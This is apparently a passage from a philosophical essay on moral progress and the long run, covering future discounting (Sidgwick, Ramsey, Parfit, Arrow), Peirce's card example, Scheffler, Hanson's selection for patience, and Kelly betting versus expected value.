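Elizabeth Anderson's *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* (2015) pays more attention to how slavery's defenders came to change their minds. White abolitionists argued from principles such as the Golden Rule and the equality of all people before God. Slaveholders accepted these principles but denied that they ruled out slavery. Asking them to imagine being slaves did not work either, because they thought black people were naturally suited to slavery. Power had biased their judgement, and Anderson thinks argument alone rarely corrects such a bias. She thinks the powerful have to face practical resistance, such as protests, escapes, strikes and revolts, which shows them that the people below them demand respect and can act for themselves.

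Appiah agrees that moral argument was not enough. According to The New York Review of Books, he holds that people had long condemned duelling, footbinding and slavery without changing anyone's behaviour, and that change came when these practices began to seem dishonourable. The reviewer doubts that any single cause can explain events on that scale.

Anderson draws a general lesson mostly from one country. In 1792, hundreds of thousands of people in Britain who had never been slaves joined an organised petition campaign against the slave trade, fifteen years before Parliament abolished it. Many countries now have laws against cruelty to animals and small children, who cannot protest, so improvement does not always require organised victims. Organised victims may still make a large difference. Parliament had heard moral arguments against slavery for decades when it voted for emancipation, less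 than two years after the Jamaican rising.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled broader evidence on resistance, though it does not separate just causes from unjust ones. Their data cover 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Nonviolent campaigns achieved their aims 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Nonviolent campaigns were usually much larger, and soldiers were more reluctant to shoot at them, which is the sort of advantage Cohen expected a fair complaint to have. But almost half of the nonviolent campaigns did not achieve their aims, and the data include only resistance large enough for somebody to record. Chenoweth later reported that success rates had fallen sharply in the 2010s, as governments learned how to respond.

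### Selection by what people want, and by war

Hayek and Hanson expected customs to spread when the groups that held them survived. In *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold* (2026), the anthropologist Manvir Singh argues instead that people keep and copy practices that *seem* to them to serve their goals. Since people everywhere want similar things, such as healthy children and protection from thieves, separate societies develop similar practices, including lullabies and healing rituals. On this account, a practice can last without working, as long as people think it works.

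Singh's filter favours justice only to the extent that people want it. *Moral progress as a counter-attractor* (2026), one of the commentaries, objects that the filter explains why cultures converge but not why their morals improve. People extended moral status to outsiders and gave up cruel punishments even though doing so went against their narrow interests. The commentary attributes these changes to empathy, reflection that overrides first impulses, and supporting institutions.

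Cofnas would dispute that these changes went against people's interests, since most people are safer where the law forbids torture. The objection is stronger where the changes helped groups that could do nothing in return. Singh also needs to say whose goals determine which practices survive. The title of another commentary, *Whose subjectivity? Power and inequality in cultural selection*, points to this problem. If slave owners decide which practices continue, practices that please them will last, whatever the slaves think. Cultural selection of this kind could explain why slavery lasted so long as easily as why it ended.

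The economist Oded Galor goes further in *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation* (2026), suggesting that conflict and inequality can help build lasting institutions. In his account, farming and other ways of getting food first made some populations more inclined to cooperate than others. As populations grew denser, they faced more outside threats, and rulers gained the power to force people to pay taxes and to build roads and canals. War and extraction turned existing cooperative habits into lasting institutions, but where those habits were missing, conflict more often divided societies and left them fragile.

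If this is right, some of the courts and public services that later helped people resist injustice exist because earlier rulers conquered and exploited their subjects. Galor's essay covers the whole of human history, and it is very hard to measure how cooperative people were before they had states, so there is a danger of inferring cooperative habits from the success they are supposed to explain. But the essay also gives a reason to doubt that we can judge the justice of a conquest by what followed it. On Galor's account, similar wars left strong states in some places and weak ones in others, depending on habits people had formed long before the wars.

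## Why the long run should matter

Our judgment of a conquest by its consequences may depend on when we stop counting them. The same is true of much smaller decisions, such as whether a walled town should let in travelling cloth traders. If the town opens its gates, it gets cheap cloth in the first year and swindlers over the next nine. It then sets up a court and buys public scales, and it prospers for ninety years, but its wealth attracts an invader and it pays tribute for the rest of the millennium. If it keeps its gates shut, it has a modest welfare of 2 every year.

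| Total welfare after | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gates open | 5 | 15 | 300 | 1,300 |
| Gates shut | 2 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |

Which policy is better changes each time the horizon moves, and one could extend the story so that it changes again at ten thousand years. Any finite horizon is arbitrary. A century is a round number only because people count in tens, and a lifetime ends on a different date for each person. Only all of time is a non-arbitrary horizon, but using it raises the problems of infinite sums and cluelessness.

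People who say that honesty wins in the long run often compare how things stand at a late date, rather than the totals up to it. Suppose the invader leaves in the year 990, and by the year 1,000 the open town is twice as happy as the closed one would have been. By that standard the open town has won, although its people have had much worse lives over the millennium. Judging by the final state gives no weight to almost a thousand years of tribute, which is hard to justify unless that state shows what the next thousand years will be like.

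### Counting all times alike

Sidgwick began with a single life in arguing that the date of happiness doesn't affect its worth. In *The Methods of Ethics* he called it self-evident that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". A person may prefer a present good because it is more certain, or expect to enjoy a week more in ten years' time because she will be richer, but the date alone gives her no reason to prefer one to the other. Sidgwick then treated the good of everybody as a whole made up of individual people's goods, much as one person's good is made up of moments, and concluded that no person's good matters more than another's. He thought an egoist who asks why he should give up a pleasure for somebody else must also answer why he should give one up for his own future self.

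Under this principle, the long run matters more than the short run only because it contains more life. The thousandth year counts exactly as much as the tenth.

The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called it "ethically indefensible" to give later enjoyments less weight, and blamed the practice on weakness of imagination. He worked out how much a nation should save if it treats all times alike and expects to last for ever. His method can be shown with a family that has £500 a year, spends £200 and saves £300. On Ramsey's illustrative scale, spending £200 gives it 3 units of enjoyment a year, and no income could give more than 8. If it saves £1 less, it gains about 1/60 of a unit now. But its whole progress towards 8 is delayed by 1/300 of a year, so it loses 1/300 of the missing 5 units, which is also 1/60. Because the gain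 and the loss are equal, £300 is the right amount. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anybody would normally suggest.

Economists usually discount later benefits by a fixed percentage a year. At 5%, a death next year counts for about 16,000 times as much as a death in two hundred years. Parfit (1981), in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, argued that the reasons people give for this are really reasons for something else. Distant predictions are often wrong, but that is a reason to discount for improbability, and some predictions become more likely with time. People can reinvest money they receive early, but not the pleasure of walking in a valley, so reinvestment is no reason to count later generations' walks for less when deciding whether to build an airport there. Our successors may be richer and need extra money less, but some of them may be poorer. Parfit advised stating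 these reasons directly instead of discounting for time.

This argument still permits one small discount. The Stern Review of the economics of climate change (2006) discounted future welfare by 0.1% a year to account for the chance that humanity will have died out. That fits Sidgwick's allowance for certainty, and still gives welfare a thousand years from now more than a third of its full weight.

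Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, also asks us to suppose that the whole universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years and nobody will notice. You would have no less reason to buy your partner a birthday present for tomorrow, although tomorrow would be a thousand years away.

### Partiality to the near

In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1995) thought equal treatment of generations reasonable in itself but rejected it because it would demand too much. If only one generation could give up some income to produce a small gain for every later generation forever, equal treatment would require it to give up nearly everything, because infinitely many small gains outweigh any finite loss.

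Arrow knew that this example is artificial, so he also considered the case where every generation has the same opportunity to invest. Ramsey had shown that each should then save a fraction 1/θ of its income, where θ measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. Arrow cited estimates that put θ at 1.5 or less, which means saving at least two-thirds. He thought nobody could demand this of any generation, and concluded that people should discount future welfare by about 1% a year. At that rate, welfare seventy years from now counts half as much as welfare today, and welfare a thousand years from now counts about 1/21,000 as much.

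Parfit had answered this argument in 1981. If we think no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount, he wrote, we should say so and not claim that later lives matter less. Suppose the same modest sacrifice would let us prevent either a disaster that would kill 1,000 people in fifty years or one that would kill 100,000 people five hundred years after that. A limit on sacrifice gives us no reason to prevent the smaller disaster instead of the larger, since preventing either takes the same sacrifice. But at Arrow's 1% rate, the 100,000 later deaths count only as much as about 690 earlier ones, so we would have to prevent the smaller disaster.

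Arrow's final argument is closer to Parfit's position than his discount rate suggests. He borrowed from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler the idea that morality allows people to give their own lives extra weight. Each generation might therefore favour itself and treat all later generations alike. Arrow cited a survey in which people valued lives saved in a hundred years only slightly more than lives saved in two hundred. But no generation controls what the next one does with its inheritance, so each has to guess how its successors will behave. Arrow argued that their choices will look roughly as if everybody discounted the future at a constant rate, although nobody does. On this account, the discount rate predicts how much a series of somewhat selfish generations will save, not what later lives are worth. Such a generation would prevent the larger disaster, because it treats all later generations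 alike.

Family ties offer another reason for partiality. Most people think they may care more about their children than about their grandchildren. Parfit accepted this, but he thought the difference should level off, since hardly anybody cares more about the fifth generation after them than about the sixth. He also denied that caring less about later generations excuses inflicting severe harm on them. In *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿* (𝛿 is the rate at which later welfare loses weight), Mogensen defends discounting for kinship against Parfit. He argues that the apparent limitations of such discounting largely disappear when the decision concerns the whole global community. Riedener replies that even a distant descendant is no less related to us than a stranger, and we still owe strangers a good deal. If our acts affect a quadrillion people, discounting them to the level of strangers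 makes little difference.

Riedener therefore looks for reasons to care less about people in the far future than about strangers alive today. The first is authenticity. People a million years from now may enjoy things we can't imagine. His invented example is "schmusic", which performers make by moving magnets around listeners who can feel magnetic fields. Someone who devotes her life to promoting goods she can't understand is like a man who praises a soup he can't taste.

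His other reason concerns meaning. Suppose Egan donates sperm to a clinic, and Djamila uses it to have a daughter and brings her up with great care. The daughter's good life gives more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's, because Djamila's character shaped it while Egan's contribution was mostly accidental. Riedener thinks that our relation to people in the far future is at best like Egan's relation to the daughter. A life governed entirely by their interests would alienate a person from everything she understands and can directly affect, so nobody has to live like that, however many future people there are. He also thinks we should do much more for the distant future than we do now.

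The argument depends on his assumption that distant lives will be very different from ours, and on his view that a good life contains things like friendship and achievement, not only pleasure. It is much weaker when applied to preventing suffering, because we can see why people shouldn't starve without understanding schmusic. It also concerns what a person has reason to do with her life, and gives no reason to think that good results are less valuable if they arrive late.

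### Peirce, Scheffler and Runge

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave a reason to care about the long run, understood as a large number of cases rather than a long time. In *The Doctrine of Chances* (1878), he argued that a probability describes how often something happens over many cases. If one in ten bags of old seed fails, a merchant can expect about a thousand failures in ten thousand bags, but any single bag either fails or doesn't.

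Peirce imagined a man who must draw one card from either of two packs. One pack has 25 red cards and one black, and the other has 25 black cards and one red. A red card sends him to eternal happiness and a black one to eternal misery. He should obviously choose the mostly red pack. But he will draw only once, so the choice can't bring him success over a series of draws, and if he draws the black card, it won't help him to know that most people who chose that pack would have drawn red.

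Peirce concluded that choosing the red pack makes sense only for a man who cares about more than his own fate. If everyone in this position chooses it, about 25 in 26 will be happy, and a man who identifies with all of them has a reason to follow the same rule. Since any limited group makes only a limited number of choices, Peirce thought that the community such a man identifies with must have no limits and reach beyond our geological epoch.

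In this argument, the long run is a large number of cases, which need not take a long time. Ten thousand farmers who buy seed on one afternoon make as long a run as one farmer who buys it every year for ten thousand years. So Peirce gives the seed seller a reason to judge her conduct by its average results over many sales, but not to prefer good results in the year 3000 to good results next year.

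Hilary Putnam objected in *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987) that a person facing Peirce's choice does not pick the red pack for anybody else's sake. The last person alive should pick it too, although she has no community left to identify with. Philosophers who treat probability as a measure of how strongly one should expect something can easily explain her choice. Peirce's argument then shows why a community does well to reason by probability, but not that an individual needs the community to do so.

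Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that people already depend on the future more than they realise. He asks readers to imagine learning that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their death. In a second case, the human race has become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, so nobody dies early but nobody is born. Scheffler thinks that many activities would then seem pointless. This is clearest for cancer research, which may take generations to succeed, but he suspects the same would be true of writing history or composing music. If he is right, the arrival of strangers not yet born matters more to us in some ways than our own survival, since we carry on happily knowing that we will die. Douglas MacLean had made a similar argument in the early 1980s, that people value research, political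 causes and monuments for what they add to a world that will outlast them.

Harry Frankfurt replied to Scheffler that people value some things, such as music and friendship, for their own sake and could go on doing so. Scheffler gives us a strong reason to want several generations to follow us, but that reason seems to be satisfied long before the millionth year. The sun will eventually make the earth uninhabitable, yet hardly anyone who knows this gives up cancer research because of it. Woody Allen's *Annie Hall* treats it as a joke when a boy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding.

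Runge (2024), in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism as a Metaethical Route to Virtue-Ethical Longtermism*, tries to derive concern for the distant future from the idea of virtue. He starts from the view, held by Philippa Foot and others, that a living thing is good or defective by the standard of its own species. An oak with deep roots is a good oak because oaks need deep roots. The standard comes from a description of how members of the species live and reproduce, and Runge argues that this must describe a way of life that can sustain the species. "Mute swans pair for life and lay a single egg" can't be part of the description, because a population that lived this way would halve in every generation.

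For most animals, the description covers only one life and the rearing of the next generation. Runge thinks it covers much more for human beings, because we know that our species has a future and that we can affect it. He imagines Martians who reliably kill their grandchildren. However common this trait was, it couldn't be part of a good Martian life, and Runge thinks it would be no better if they left behind machines to kill their remote descendants. It follows that no human trait can be a virtue if people know that it will lead to human extinction. Empathy, for example, wouldn't be a virtue if it made people ignore every danger to later generations. If an asteroid had destroyed humanity a thousand years ago, it would have been an accident, but if one did so next year, it would show that something was wrong with our societies.

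Runge makes survival a condition that virtues must meet, but he does not say that whatever survives is virtuous. Still, a great many ways of life meet this condition. Slave societies lasted for thousands of years, and Runge allows that the survival of a small group living in hardship might be enough, provided its members could still live virtuously. He also says that if greed destroyed our species in the far future, this would be bad because it would show that many people had been vicious, not because later people would miss out on happiness. The last generation might reasonably object that this leaves out what was done to them.

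### Keynes and Nagel

John Maynard Keynes wrote in *A Tract on Monetary Reform* (1923) that "in the long run we are all dead". He was criticising economists who said that if the money supply doubled, prices would eventually double and everything else would be as before. He complained that such economists can only tell people in a storm that the sea will be flat again once it has passed. People often quote his remark about the long run as a reason not to care about posterity, but Keynes was not indifferent to later generations. Five years later he gave Ramsey the argument about saving £1 less, which shows how much a nation should put aside for them.

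Keynes's remark does count against people who look only at the final state. In 1830 someone could have correctly told an American slave that slavery would be gone within forty years. The forecast would not have helped a slave who died in 1840, and his life is part of the total. So anyone who counts all times alike should agree with Keynes.

In *The Absurd* (1971), Thomas Nagel discussed the complaint that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. He replied that if that is true, then by the same token nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our acts won't matter then.

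We may be able to affect people in the distant future, although they can't affect us. If we can, some of what we do now will matter in a million years, and the complaint that none of it will is false. Nagel pointed out that if an act doesn't matter at all, it would not help for it to go on not mattering for a million years. This is a problem for the view that conduct gets its value from lasting. A kindness that everybody has forgotten after a week was still good for the person who received it. Longtermists can accept all this, because they hold that future lives will matter when people live them.

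### Selection for patience

Some writers think that people who plan further ahead will eventually replace those who don't, which would settle the argument about horizons. Ramsey's paper ends with an early model of this, in which families live for ever and each has its own discount rate. Families save if their rate is below the interest rate and borrow if it is above. Ramsey showed that society then divides into the thrifty, who reach the highest enjoyment possible, and the improvident, who have just enough to stay alive. This can happen quickly. If the interest rate is 3% and θ is 1.5, a family that discounts by 1% a year will be spending almost four times as much after a century as at the start, while one that discounts by 5% will be spending about a quarter as much.

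Hanson predicts something similar for nations, religions and firms in *Long Views Are Coming*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Predators plan for the length of a chase. Farmers had to learn to plan a year ahead to keep enough grain for the winter and for sowing in spring. Organisations today can make modest plans over a few years. Hanson argues that if competition continues for long enough, it will produce groups that care about the distant future and can plan for it, and that these groups will come to dominate. He thinks this would be very good, because people would stop neglecting the future, and he urges anyone who cares about the future to help some group learn to plan further ahead.

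*Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, on Overcoming Bias, notes that returns on investment have long been well above the rate of economic growth. A group that took a long view could therefore buy influence over the future cheaply, but few seem to do so. Projects that cost more than a billion dollars take up about 8% of world output, and they usually run late and cost more than they are worth. Hanson offers a biological explanation for people's impatience. A child carries half of each parent's genes, so genes should lead a parent to value a benefit to the child a generation from now about half as much as a benefit to herself today. That implies a discount rate of roughly 2.5% a year, not far from actual rates of return.

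In *Long Views Are Competitive*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that a longer horizon leaves people less free to pursue what they want. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours doesn't need to eat, and can make art, fall in love and betray her friends, but someone who cares about the next ten years has to work and keep her friends. A nation that wants to prosper for a century has to worry about its birth rate, its debts and its rivals.

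These predictions about who will survive may well be right, but whether we should admire the survivors is a separate question. A family that plans a thousand years ahead to rule its neighbours is as patient as one that does so to cure diseases. Hanson's patient groups care about *their own* future, so they might neglect most future people. He admits that he is uneasy about powerful groups whose preferences differ from those of ordinary people, but he fears that ordinary people will go on neglecting the future if they keep control.

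### Almost certain success

Selection also favours a certain attitude to risk. Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes everything she owns on a fair coin. Heads multiplies her fortune by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. On average, a round multiplies it by (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so after 100 rounds the average result is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, times her original stake.

But one head and one tail together multiply her fortune by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. In 100 rounds, the median gambler throws fifty of each and ends with 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.005, of what she started with. A gambler's chance of being ahead is about 14% after 100 rounds and about one in 7,000 after 1,000. The average is high because of a few enormous winners. After 100 rounds, more than half of it comes from gamblers who throw at least 71 heads, which about one in 60,000 does.

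The seed seller's gains and losses added together, so the more often she sold honest seed, the more certain it became that honesty had done better. But when gains and losses multiply, repetition can make it more and more certain that the bet with the better average has done worse.

In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler should stake if she wants her fortune to grow as fast as possible over a long run of bets. If she stakes a share *f* of it in this game and keeps the rest, heads multiplies her fortune by 1 + 0.5*f* and tails by 1 − 0.4*f*. A head and a tail together multiply it by

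(1 + 0.5*f*)(1 − 0.4*f*) = 1 + 0.1*f* − 0.2*f*²,

which is largest when *f* is 1/4. She should therefore stake a quarter of her fortune in each round.

| Share staked | Average after 100 rounds | Median after 100 rounds | Chance of being ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 3.5 | 1.9 | 69% |
| 50% | 12 | 1 | 46% |
| 100% | 131 | 0.005 | 14% |

After 100 rounds, a gambler who follows Kelly's rule has about a 96% chance of being richer than one who stakes everything each round, and this chance approaches certainty as the game goes on. It also approaches certainty against anyone who always stakes some other fixed share. In simple models of financial markets, investors who bet this way end up with nearly all the wealth.

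The economist Paul Samuelson objected for decades, including in a 1979 article, to treating this as a proof that everybody should follow Kelly's rule. A strategy that is almost certain to leave a gambler with more money may not have the best expected consequences, because those also depend on how much she gains or loses in the remaining cases. If each extra pound is worth the same to her however rich she is, she does best on average by staking everything every time. If doubling her money is always worth the same to her, she should follow Kelly's rule and stake a quarter. If she is more cautious, and an extra pound is worth only a quarter as much to her once her fortune has doubled, she should stake about 12%. In all three cases, the best share to stake is the same whether she plays once or a million times.

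Samuelson was right about this, so the claim that right action leads to long-run success can mean two things. Suppose a civilisation can gamble in the same way with the size of its population, and every life in it is equally worth living. Someone who judges acts by their expected total welfare must recommend staking everything in every round, although the civilisation would almost certainly have died out after 1,000 rounds. Someone who wants whatever will almost certainly do better in the long run must recommend staking a quarter each time, which gives up most of the expected lives. A consequentialist can avoid the first recommendation by holding that extra lives add less value when there are already many, or that we should be cautious about risking everyone. But she must then defend that view on other grounds, because the mathematics of the long run doesn't support it.

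Sharing brings the two standards closer together. If ten gamblers each toss their own coin, then pool their money and divide it equally after every round, their fortunes typically grow by about 4% a round instead of shrinking by 5%. With a thousand gamblers, the growth is almost exactly 5%. They form the kind of community Peirce described, and each can expect to receive the average. This works only if the coin tosses are independent. A nuclear war or a worldwide plague is more like a single toss that decides everyone's fortune at once, in which case a thousand gamblers are no better off than one.
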